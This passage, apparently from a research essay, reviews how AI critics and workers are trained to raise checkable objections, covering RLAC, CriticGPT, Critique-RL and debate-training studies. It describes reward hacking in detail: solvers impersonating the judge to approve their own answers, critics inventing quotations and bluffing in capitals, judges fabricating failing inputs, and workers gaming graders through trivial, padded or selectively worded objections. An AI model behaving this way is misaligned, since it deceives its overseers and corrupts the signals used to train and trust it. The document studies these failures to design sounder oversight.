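The gains in programming were smaller. Across several benchmarks, RLAC raised the average score of one base model from 50.8 to 53.2 and of another from 55.1 to 56.6. A method that ran the dataset's ready-made tests reached 52.3 and 55.9. RLAC used fewer training problems than that method (2,000 versus about 22,000) and ran fewer tests (192,000 versus 7.86 million).

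Two variations show that the method depends on the validator's verdicts and on a critic that keeps learning. When the researchers replaced the verdicts with random ones, the smaller model's FactScore fell from 0.619 before training to 0.607. When they froze the critic, the score rose to 0.825, but partly because the generator had learned to write less. It produced 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 with a critic that kept learning.

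RLAC is good evidence that training on checked claims can produce a useful critic, but it provides little evidence about whether such a critic would raise few enough false alarms to work with. By the end of training on biographies, about 60% of the critic's objections were false alarms, partly because the generator was making fewer errors by then. Under a penalty of c = 3, that critic would average 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 per objection. It had no reason to be more careful, because failed objections carried no penalty and it had to object to something in every text. That suits a critic that directs an automatic validator, but a worker's false alarms take up a planner's time.

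### Rewards that depend on a revision

RLAC's validator examines only the text the critic has read. Other researchers reward a critic based on what happens when someone acts on its advice.

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic on mathematical problems. A fixed model answered a question, the critic commented, and the model answered again. The researchers first tried three rewards based on the second answer. Rewarding a correct second answer, or improvement over the first, made the critic too cautious. It protected right answers but hardly improved at repairing wrong ones. The third reward gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. This critic repaired more answers but did little to stop the model from changing right answers to wrong ones. The critic did not learn to judge both right and wrong answers well under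 any of the three rewards.

They therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earned a reward of 1 if its verdict on the existing answer agreed with the answer key. In the second, it also earned a reward for a correct revision. On the MATH benchmark, the smaller of their two main models solved 36.9% of problems alone and 44.2% with a critic trained only to imitate examples. The first stage raised this to 45.9% and the second to 48.6%.

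The second stage also gave the critic more training, so the revision reward may not account for all of the last 2.7 points. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, made a fairer comparison. Their critic received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, plus, when it had correctly rejected a wrong answer, the share of eight revised answers that were right. They first trained the critic with the verdict reward alone, then continued training either with or without the revision reward. The table shows the percentage of competition problems that the solver got right after one round of criticism.

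| Critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.5 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Verdict reward throughout | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Revision reward added later | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

Most of the improvement came without any reward for revisions. Leaving that reward out reduced the improvement by 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points, which seems a modest loss for a developer who has reasons to avoid it.

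A revision may be good for reasons unrelated to the criticism. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, studied creative writing and research reports, where no answer key exists. They trained critics with three rewards, all computed by an AI judge. For the first reward, the judge saw only the original text and the criticism. For the second, it compared the original with the revision. For the third, used in a method called TAIScore, it saw all three texts and assessed whether the criticism identified a real weakness, whether the writer followed it and whether that weakness improved.

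On a writing benchmark where the original texts scored 72.33, revision improved the score by these amounts:

| Feedback the writer received | Gain |
|---|---|
| None, only a second try | 0.97 |
| TAIScore criticism of a different text | 0.55 |
| Critic rewarded for the criticism alone | 1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for the revision | 2.11 |
| Critic rewarded through TAIScore | 2.78 |

A second try without any criticism produced almost half the gain achieved with the critic that was rewarded for revisions. A reward based on the revision would credit the critic with that gain too. TAIScore assigns credit more accurately, but it requires a close examination of how the writer responded. The critic whose reward didn't depend on seeing a revision came close to the one rewarded for revisions, though the judge rated its criticisms as a whole and may have been influenced by style.

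Tasks with definite answers have the same problem with assigning credit. *ReCrit* (2026) trains models to handle criticism in scientific questions. Rewarding only the final solution produced a gain of 0.17, hardly more than the untrained model's 0.11. The reward became useful once it distinguished between repairing, preserving, damaging and failing to change a solution.

### Which signals a myopic scheme may use

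MONA's ban on rewarding observed consequences rules out some of these rewards. A developer can identify them by asking whether the check would have given the same result if the worker had stayed silent. Line 88 of the export reads `tax_region` whether or not the worker objects, so a reward can depend on checking it. The ban does rule out a reward based on the planner's revised subgoal, because the planner made that revision only in response to the objection.

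| Signal | Usable in a myopic scheme? | Main difficulty for a worker's objection |
|---|---|---|
| A named claim about existing work proves true (RLAC) | Yes | The claim has to be one that a validator can check |
| The verdict agrees with an answer key (first stage of Critique-RL, verdict reward in RefCritic) | Yes | Subgoals rarely have answer keys, and the verdict may be right for the wrong reason |
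| A judge rates the criticism without seeing a revision (Kim and colleagues) | Yes | Style may sway the judge |
| The revision is correct or better (second stage of Critique-RL, RefCritic, Kim and colleagues) | No | The reward depends on how the recipient reacted |
| The recipient followed the advice and the weakness improved (TAIScore) | No | The same, even though the credit is more accurate |

Testing the worker's proposed fix on a copy of the database is a way of inspecting the worker's action, much like opening a merged file to see what it contains. The result depends only on the fix and the copy, and nobody on the project has responded yet. The case is less obvious because there would be no fix to test if the worker had said nothing.

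Having a frozen model revise the plan within the episode doesn't get around the restriction, because the worker can learn to sway that model, as the agent did in the loan experiment. In mathematics, a critic can also influence the model more crudely, by giving away the answer. Tang and colleagues screened their initial training examples for criticisms that leaked the solution.

To find out whether the scheme works, the developer may still record whether plans improved after objections, but these records must not affect the worker's reward.

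### Early critics at OpenAI

Before any of these methods existed, researchers knew that critics can find more flaws and also raise more bad objections. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to imitate human criticisms of summaries. People asked to find as many flaws as they could found about 50% more when they had eight model-written criticisms to choose from than when they worked alone. Some summaries contained a deliberate, well-hidden flaw, which people found 45% of the time with help and 27% without.

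Assisted readers found more minor, major and critical flaws, with the largest increase in minor ones. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms from assisted readers to be valid, compared with 73% from unassisted readers, so the help did little harm to accuracy. This doesn't show how accurate the model was by itself, because the readers chose which of its suggestions to use.

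Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a model that criticizes computer code. Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into AI-written code, described each bug, and then ranked several criticisms of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict their rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write criticisms that the reward model scored highly. It caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced human reviewers, who took about 50 minutes per example. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its criticisms to human ones 63% of the time.

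But CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised petty points far more often than people did. Nobody tested its claims against the code when setting the reward, so a false claim lowered its reward only to the extent that the raters, and the model imitating them, detected the error. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

McAleese and colleagues found that a criticism with more claims was more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include a spurious one. They made the trade-off adjustable. For each piece of code, the system generated 28 candidate criticisms and chose the one with the highest value of

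reward-model score + m × number of passages criticised

A larger m produced longer criticisms, with more real bugs and more imaginary ones. The researchers could not say which setting was best, since that depends on what happens to the criticisms afterwards. A planner can settle the same tradeoff when setting the penalty c, by deciding how sure a worker should be before it interrupts.

### Trivial complaints and long lists

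The basic rule gives every upheld objection the same reward, which favours trivial objections because they are the easiest to prove. With a penalty of c = 3 for a failed objection, a worker that is certain it has found a misspelt comment in the database schema has an expected reward of 1 for objecting. If it is 80% sure that the next step will stop billing, its expected reward for objecting is 0.2.

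The developer can correct this by multiplying both the reward and the penalty by a weight w for seriousness. The expected reward becomes w·(p − (1 − p)·c), which changes how much the worker gains from reporting different flaws but not how confident it must be for an objection to be worthwhile. If a broken nightly job has weight 1 and a misspelt comment 0.05, the worker expects to gain more from the uncertain warning about billing (0.2) than from the certain one about spelling (0.05). To keep the worker from inflating the weight, the grader can give full weight only to flaws that break a condition the planner stated. The warning sign is that the share of objections upheld rises while the share citing such a condition falls.

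A worker can also exploit the grader by listing many guesses in one objection. Suppose the grader upholds an objection if any of its claims is true, and the worker has only vague suspicions, each with an independent 20% chance of being right. An objection that lists seven of them has a 1 − 0.8⁷ = 79% chance of including a true one, which is above the 75% threshold. If the grader scores each claim separately, each guess has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, so the worker does better to leave them all out.

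Scoring each claim separately rewards a worker for splitting one flaw into several claims. Wu and colleagues point out a similar problem with checking every fact in a text. A sentence about Aaron Kwok can yield the facts that he is a singer, that he is a Hong Kong singer and that he is a renowned Hong Kong singer, and each counts separately. In the same way, a worker could report that the export reads the column, that line 88 reads it and that the billing query reads it. The grader should give one reward for all claims that a single repair would settle. A developer can detect guessing by watching for more claims per objection and a lower share upheld. To detect splitting, the developer can watch for several upheld claims about the same line.

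### Too many objections, or none

A worker that objects too often has usually learned that bad objections increase its expected reward. The penalty may be too small for the amount of checking, or the grader may consistently miss some kinds of bad objection. The developer can measure q by giving the grader objections known to be false and counting how many it catches, then recalculate c from the formula. The developer should repeat the measurement as training changes the worker's objections. Training should also include many sound subgoals, so that the worker regularly sees cases where it should not object. The clearest warning sign is a rising rate of objections to subgoals that the developer knows to be sound.

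Silence is harder to notice, and it can perpetuate itself. If early objections mostly fail, the worker may stop objecting before it learns to object well. Its reward is then always 0, which gives it nothing to learn from. A developer might start with a small c and raise it as the worker's objections improve. Even without an explicit penalty, reinforcement learning made CriticGPT more conservative. Its claims were more often correct, but it missed more problems.

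A more direct remedy is to plant flaws in some of the training subgoals, as the programmers did for CriticGPT. The developer knows where these flaws are and can deduct m from the worker's reward for missing one, without waiting for consequences. If the worker treats every subgoal as a possible test, objecting has a higher expected reward than not objecting when p exceeds c/(1 + c + m). With c = 3 and m = 2, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%.

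Planted flaws have to be hard enough to be informative. McAleese and colleagues asked the programmers to confirm that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers also warn that inserted bugs differ from models' natural errors, so a worker could become good at spotting planted flaws and still overlook a planner's ordinary mistakes.

The worker may be withholding objections if it misses many planted flaws, or if it can recognise flaws that it doesn't report. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at telling whether a summary was flawed than at pointing out the flaw, and OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) adds that this gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. A developer can look for the same gap by asking a copy of the worker, outside training, whether each subgoal contains a mistake, and comparing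 its answers with the objections the worker raised. Some of the difference will come from concerns that the worker cannot prove, because any penalty for failed claims tends to discourage it from raising them.

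## Whether the format limits rewards for rhetoric

All the reward rules so far depend on a grader that responds to whether a claim is true. If the grader also responds to tone, training will teach the worker which tone earns the most reward. The form is supposed to prevent this. Suppose a worker writes two versions of the objection about `tax_region` with the same quotation, line number and test. In one, the worker adds that the export will stop with an error, and in the other, that billing will collapse and no competent engineer would approve the step. The test fails for both, so a grader that scores only the test gives them the same reward.

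### Why wording should drop out

Let k stand for the checkable claims in an objection and u for the words around them. The worker makes the claims k with probability π(k), then phrases them as u with probability π(u | k). If the grader's checks produce a reward f(k) that is the same for every phrasing, the worker's expected reward is

Σₖ Σᵤ π(k)·π(u | k)·f(k) = Σₖ π(k)·f(k)

When the reward depends only on the claims, phrasing drops out of the expected reward because, for any given claims, the probabilities of all the phrasings add up to 1. The worker can raise its expected reward only by making better claims. It may keep a habit of alarming prose from earlier training, but this reward doesn't strengthen the habit. RLAC's biography training came close to this condition because its validator checked only the critic's claim, not the stated reason for it.

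The conclusion holds only if f does not depend on u. Suppose instead that tone alone can raise the chance that the grader upholds an objection it would otherwise reject, and call the increase d. An upheld objection earns 1 and a rejected one loses c, so the tone adds d·(1 + c) to the expected reward. If d is ten percentage points, this is 0.4 when c is 3 and 1.2 when c is 11. A penalty high enough to deter bluffing when few claims are checked therefore also increases the reward for persuasion, which is another reason to check more claims rather than raise the penalty.

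### Where wording gets back in

Tone has the most room to influence the grader when it judges how serious a flaw is. If a worker can persuade the grader that a misspelt comment in the schema will mislead whoever maintains billing, reporting it could earn as much as reporting a broken nightly job, which is twenty times what it should earn. Even a grader that gives full weight only to flaws that break a stated condition still has to judge whether a given flaw does.

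Relevance can be similarly hard to judge. A failing export is clearly relevant to "All nightly jobs must keep running". But if the planner had written "Keep the reports usable", the worker could show that one report will lose a column and then argue that nobody can use the report without it. The grader can easily confirm that the column will be missing, but a fluent argument can persuade the grader that the report will be unusable without enough evidence for that claim.

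A worker can also mislead by choosing which true facts to mention. It might prove that the export reads `tax_region` but leave out a note in the same folder saying that a colleague will replace the export tonight, before the planner drops the column. Every claim on the form would pass. Even if the worker has to write plainly, a reward for upheld claims gives it no reason to mention the note.

An unchecked sentence can affect how readers judge the rest of an objection. For example, the worker might add that three other jobs "almost certainly" have the same problem. A developer can reduce this risk by showing the grader only the field it needs at each step and leaving out any text outside the fields. However, the planner may still see that text and act on it.

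### Debate training at Google DeepMind

Debate training puts a critic under similar pressure. Two models argue in front of a weaker model, whose verdict sets their reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compares debate training with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a single model learns to satisfy an AI judge.

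In the set-up, a solver called Alice answers a competition-style mathematics problem, and a critic called Bob argues against her answer. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both parts and learns from both. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that stays fixed. It votes eight times, independently, on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is the rest, so six votes for Alice give her 0.75 and him 0.25. Both can reason privately, but the judge sees only what they choose to present.

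The researchers kept the correct answers out of the debate training and used them only to measure the results. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

To track the judge's performance, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

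TP counts right answers that the judge accepts, and TN counts wrong answers that it rejects. FP counts wrong answers that it accepts, and FN counts right answers that it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth has an MCC of about 0. A judge can have high accuracy even if it accepts nearly every wrong answer. If 75 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts 74 of them and 24 of the 25 wrong ones has an accuracy of 75% but an MCC of only 0.08.

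Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak. This stability is useful because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

| Source of the solver's reward | Correct answers at the peak |
|---|---|
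| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the answer key, or about two percentage points. The comparison includes three runs without a critic, four with one and one with the answer key. Debate training also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver to solve problems, so some of the delay in reward hacking may reflect slower learning.

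Without a critic, the solver used crude tricks, writing commentary in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic and approved its own work. It did this in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

One published case uses a math problem in which a boss adds letters numbered 1 to 9 to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for the afternoon's typing. The solver got 128 by treating letter 9 as the first one typed after lunch. It then made up agreement from the critic and the judge, and the real judge did agree.

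The right answer is 704. One counterexample is enough to refute the solver's assumption. If letter 1 is still on the pile, the secretary may type it before the boss brings letter 9. A grader could confirm that in a few seconds, even if they couldn't find the full count.

Tricks like this spread quickly because they fit any problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the data, they found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same for every question, while mathematical skill is more specific. Objections would probably follow the same pattern, since an alarming tone can accompany any subgoal, while line 88 is evidence about only one.

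### What the critic learned

Adding a critic gave the judge better information but also gave the critic a reason to manipulate the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for exceeding them. All three limits kept the game balanced, although at 150 words Bob used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. Alice's accuracy still stayed stable at that limit.

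Kenton and colleagues conclude that critics will probably hack the judge unless the designer restricts them. To limit persuasion, they also told the judge to ignore persuasive language and to assess Bob critically, and in one version of Bob's prompt they described him as an honest broker who should confirm correct solutions. Bob often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded and behaved the same as when he was told to attack.

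Some of Bob's critiques were excellent by the standards of the objection form. One problem asked for the smallest value of an expression, and Alice's answer depended on a certain sum reaching its lower bound. Bob pointed out that the relevant cubic equation has only one real root at that bound, but the problem needs three positive ones. The judge checked this and ruled against Alice. On another problem, Alice answered correctly and Bob accused her of contradicting herself about when a formula applies. The judge checked the algebra and rejected the accusation. If Bob had needed a witness, he would have had to name a solution that Alice had missed or one that failed, and there was none.

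The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Bob now relied mainly on bluffing. He regularly invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, often in capitals, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply improved the judge's decisions, and the solver's accuracy almost matched its level under the normal judge without a reply. But her replies also became more aggressive, with accusations and capitals.

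In the team's blog post, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques in which Bob demanded a verdict against Alice because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They can tolerate some of this because they keep only Alice's first answer after training, so Bob may lie as long as the pressure improves her answers. The developer of an objecting worker, by contrast, wants to keep the critic. The 45% figure therefore shows that a critic can help train a better solver, but it doesn't show that a planner should trust the critic's objections.

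### Which tricks a claim check would catch

The study had no separate step for checking claims. The judge read everything and gave one verdict, without a search tool or a calculator. The table compares the models' tricks with what a claim check of the kind described earlier would probably do. (The invented arithmetic comes from a variant in which the researchers instructed Bob to mislead a weakened judge.)

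| What the models did | What a claim check would do |
|---|---|
| Invented quotations | Reject them, because a text search finds no match |
| Claimed that the solver had misread the problem | Usually settle the matter by comparing the problem with the solver's opening lines |
| Invented arithmetic errors | Expose them by repeating the calculation |
| Wrote at length, in bold and capitals | Find nothing to reject; the style earns nothing unless it affects a judgement of seriousness or relevance |
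| Pretended to be the judge | Ignore the text if a program does the checking; a language model might still be influenced |
| Complained about ambiguous wording in the problem | Uphold the claim if the ambiguity is real, and leave open whether it matters |
| Pointed out a skipped step in a correct solution | Uphold the claim, although the final answer is right |

A claim check would catch invented evidence fairly reliably and remove most of the reward for empty emphasis. It would do less about complaints that are true but trivial. For instance, Bob learned to ask whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. This occasionally won him a vote or two but rarely a majority, so the judge was already discounting trivial complaints to some extent without a separate check of seriousness.

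The word limit dealt with verbosity with less effort than checking would take, but it can't be used to separate false sentences from true ones. A worker's form may need both a word limit and checking, though some nuance would be lost.

One side experiment supports rewarding truth directly. The researchers froze Alice's solutions and trained Bob with the answer key. Bob learned to classify the solutions reasonably well when he was rewarded for giving the correct verdict himself, but he improved only slowly when he was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade. A worker in the same position could correctly identify a flawed subgoal and still get little reward for arguing against it. If the grader ran the worker's test, it could credit the worker without being persuaded.

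Another experiment suggests that a tidy layout may not be enough to prevent hacking. Kenton and colleagues required Alice to present her solution in short numbered steps so that the judge could assess them one at a time. Her accuracy peaked lower than it did without the rule, and the hacking eventually became worse. The researchers suspect that the formatting rules diverted effort from the mathematics. The layout made the steps easier to check, but the judge still gave a single verdict on the whole solution and did not have to check each one.

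### Judges that do not check

Whether the judge checks is central to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The study tested whether a critic helps a weaker model, the judge, recognise wrong answers to 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. It involved no training. The critic could agree or disagree with an answer. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the model that wrote the answer argued for it with no critic present.

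The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's verdicts of one kind that are right) with recall (the share of answers of that kind that the judge identifies). Another AI model also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had checked anything itself.

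| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
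| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings that gained, the judge treated the critic's disagreement as a claim to check. They gained mostly because the judge accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairings, the judge checked less once a critic had spoken, and instead took the disagreement as testimony and summarised it.

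In one of the programming problems, a critic's objection helped the judge catch a faulty program. The program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, or report that no such tree exists. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples printed in the problem, marked them correct and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out that the program accepts totals that are too small, the judge worked out that a tree with three nodes needs a total of at least 5, saw that the program would accept 3, and rejected it.

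With gpt-oss, a correct objection had no effect. The faulty program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer was 1, and the critic named this input. The judge responded with a table and claimed that the program prints 1 in that case because of a special rule, but the program contained no such rule. The judge gave the wrong verdict with 99% confidence. Running the program on that input would have shown that the critic was right.

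The critic was also wrong to say that the program would print 0. A grader that required every detail to be correct might reject the objection even though the flaw was real. This problem doesn't arise if the critic supplies only the input and the grader finds the output, as in RLAC.

Critics invented evidence more often where checking takes effort. They wrongly rejected between 3.0% and 10.7% of the programming answers, and at most 1.7% of the puzzle answers. Many of the wrong rejections of programming answers included a made-up account of how the program runs. One critic left out a line that updates a counter, concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3, and repeated the claim after the other model pointed out the omission. Such an account looks plausible to a judge that reads the code without running it.

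The results suggest but don't prove that a form helps only if the grader uses its contents. In both pairings without a gain, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so even a judge that checked everything might have gained nothing. There were only five pairings, and no human has confirmed the AI reviewer's labels.

The size of the gain also depends on the judge. For the first pairing in the table, the gain fell to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt and to 3.3 points with a larger judge, in both cases because the judge got better at assessing answers without a critic. A grader that could find the flaw itself would benefit less from the worker's objection.

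Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for checks that could prove the critics wrong, rather than for disagreement in general. This is close to the proposal for workers, but Elasky and colleagues didn't train a critic this way.

They also found that many tests in BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks, expect something that the instructions don't support, as some of TestJack's do. One task asks for a series of dates, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the test requires nine. An automated review found some defect in 57% of the tasks, most often instructions with more than one reasonable interpretation. A worker rewarded for confirmed failures would have a reason to look for tests like these.

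### Quotations as an early claim check

An earlier debate study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), used a simple kind of claim check. Two models argued over questions about a story that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote the story, and a program searched it for the exact words of each quotation, then marked the quotation as verified or unverified before the judge saw it.

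As with the quotation checks described earlier, a match proved only that the words were there, and the judge still had to decide whether they supported the answer. Suppose a company's manual says that `tax_region` "is required only for accounts opened before 2019". A worker could quote only "is required" and pass an exact-match check. Requiring whole sentences would prevent this, but the worker could still quote a sentence that a later page corrects.

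According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can read the whole passage. Some of the earlier gain probably came from showing the judge evidence it could not otherwise see. In later experiments on mathematics, code and logic, where a weak judge had all the information, debate helped less or not at all.

A grader of objections can usually open any file in the project but doesn't have time to read them all, so an exact file name and line number still save it a great deal of searching.

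### Choosing among many arguments

Training debaters is expensive, and Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested a cheaper substitute in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). The researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. They then imitated training by favouring the solutions and critiques that scored well with a weak judge. Suppose someone draws n solutions at random, with repetition, and keeps the one that the judge rates highest. The solution with rank r out of N, counting up from the worst, comes out on top with probability

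(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With ten draws from 50 solutions, the judge's favourite is selected about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. Raising the number of draws, n, selects more strongly for solutions the judge prefers, and the researchers can vary the selection pressure on the critic separately.

In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued about 28 programming, formal-proof and puzzle questions. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing and less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Also selecting the most effective critiques barely changed the solver's accuracy on any of the three kinds of question.

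The experiment is only weak evidence that critics need no training, because it would have missed small effects and it measured whether the solver's answers improved, not whether the critiques were honest. It also picked the best argument for each question separately, so it can't show a model discovering one trick that works on every question. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, by contrast, frozen critics did no better than having no critic.

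The models also had no private space to think. A critic would often name several supposed flaws and withdraw them before reaching a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust it. A grader that scored each claim separately could still uphold the claim about the real flaw. Ideally, the worker would test its guesses in private and submit only the claim that held up.

Kenton and colleagues also cite a concurrent project that trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. The solver's answers improved there too, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious criticism. The share of correct answers can therefore rise while the objections get worse.

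### How to isolate the effect of the format

These studies change several things at once. Debate adds a second model, more text and a competing view, and the word limits add a restriction. To isolate the format's effect, a developer could train four groups of workers on the same subgoals, some of which contain planted flaws.

| | Grader reads the objection and decides | Grader checks the claims |
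|---|---|---|
| Worker writes freely | Ordinary persuasion | Grader has to find the claims in the text first |
| Worker fills in the form | Tidy layout without checks | The full proposal |

All four groups would need the same word limit, and all graders would need the same model, tools and time. If workers who write freely do as well as those who use the form when the grader checks claims, the benefit comes from checking and the form adds little. If the form helps even when the grader only reads, it may be because the form makes workers think more carefully.

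The developer could measure the effect of rhetoric directly by having another model rewrite finished objections in a flat or an alarming style without changing their claims. If the reward depends only on checked claims, the score should not change. The developer should repeat the measurement during training, since a worker may learn what sways its grader only after thousands of attempts. The developer could also add to some projects facts that defeat an otherwise convincing objection, such as the note about tonight's replacement of the export, and count how often each group leaves them out.

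Some existing results partly address this question. OSVERIFY compared judging whole proofs with judging single errors, but its proposer had not been trained to get errors accepted. Elasky and colleagues changed the judge's instructions. Their original prompt required a concrete failing input before the judge could call a program wrong. It also told the judge to trace an example, distrust the author's defence and accept the program when in doubt. They removed all four instructions together, so the effect of requiring a failing input cannot be isolated.

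With Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, removing them raised macro-F1 from 0.692 to 0.774 in consultancy and hardly changed it in debate. With gpt-oss-20B, scores fell in both settings, partly because the judge more often produced answers that the software couldn't parse.

The researchers had tried the simpler prompt because the Qwen judge sometimes overruled two debaters who had both correctly called a program sound. It had made up a failing input because the rules required one. In one case it described a bug in a line that the program never reaches under the conditions the judge named. The judge could not run the program, so the rule meant to keep out unsupported objections led it to make some itself.

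## Sound objections the format cannot express

The judge that made up a failing input was wrong about the program, but a worker that is right about a subgoal may also have no failing input, quotation or counterexample to offer. A rule that demands one puts the worker under the same pressure to make something up. The table lists seven kinds of sound objection that may lack such evidence, with examples from the database migration.

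| Kind of objection | What the worker would like to report | Field it can't fill |
|---|---|---|
| Harm after the episode | "Other teams will start relying on the temporary tax table, and in a year nobody will dare to remove it." | Witness: the harm doesn't exist yet |
| Many small faults | "This step adds three minutes to the nightly run, and 39 other steps do the same." | Words objected to: no single instruction is wrong |
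| A trained sense that something is wrong | "This script resembles ones that lose data, but I can't tell where." | Claim |
| Disagreement about values or priorities | "Customers should hear about the move first, even if that delays it." | Why it matters: the plan breaks no stated condition |
| A risk stated as a probability | "There is a 5% chance that nobody can restore the backup." | Witness: one backup can't confirm or refute "5%" |
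| Evidence too costly to gather in time | "The new index may fail at full size, but a full trial takes two days." | Witness |
| Advice to stop | "The old system closes in March anyway. Cancel the migration." | Alternative |

A worker can make some of these objections checkable on the spot. If it objects that the annual tax report will fail next April, it can set the clock forward on a copy of the database and run the report now. It can't run a similar test to find out what other teams will do with a temporary table.

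Whether a worker can support the objection about small delays depends on how much it can see. If the nightly run has 90 minutes to spare, 40 steps that each add three minutes will make it finish half an hour late. A worker with the whole list could prove this by adding up the delays, but a worker that knows only its own step can report only a three-minute delay, which is harmless by itself. The grader's method may add to the problem. OSVERIFY, for example, scores a proof by its single most convincing error, so a dozen moderate errors count for no more than one.

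The penalty for rejected objections suits claims that the planner will treat as facts, but it also deters warnings about unlikely disasters. With c = 3, a worker should object only when it is at least 75% sure, so it would never claim that the backup is unreadable when it sees only a 5% chance of that. But if losing the records would cost €2 million, a 5% chance of losing them is an expected loss of €100,000, and a trial restore might take an afternoon.

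Advice to cancel the migration fails the checks on the alternative, because cancelling doesn't carry out the subgoal. If the worker can prove that the old system closes in March, it still earns the credit for that claim and misses only the extra credit. If it just thinks that the migration isn't worth the disruption, or that customers should hear about it first, it has nothing for a grader to check. A grader that upheld such an objection would be taking a side, and the worker would learn which side the grader usually takes.

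The most serious loss may be objections that rest on a trained sense that something is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) argues that human experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more cases than those where they can give an argument a layperson could check step by step in a reasonable time. An expert may trust a concept because it has worked many times before, without being able to derive it from anything simpler. A model that has read thousands of migration scripts could be in the same position when it objects to one. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that even when an AI's own reasoning is short, the version a person could judge may be too long for the AI to write out.

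### Objections that take hours to find

Some flaws can be found only by redoing the work. Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, gave AI agents 111 published physics papers that used Quantum ESPRESSO, a program that calculates the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. For each paper, a fresh agent running Claude Opus 4.6 read the text, wrote a summary and a plan, reran some of the calculations and compared its results with the published ones. Each agent had a loose limit of two to four hours.

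The instructions never asked for criticism, but the agents raised 88 substantive concerns about 47 of the papers. They raised 85 of these only after running a calculation: 22 while investigating one that had failed, 49 when comparing a successful one with the paper, and 14 after a further cross-check. They raised the other three while reading.

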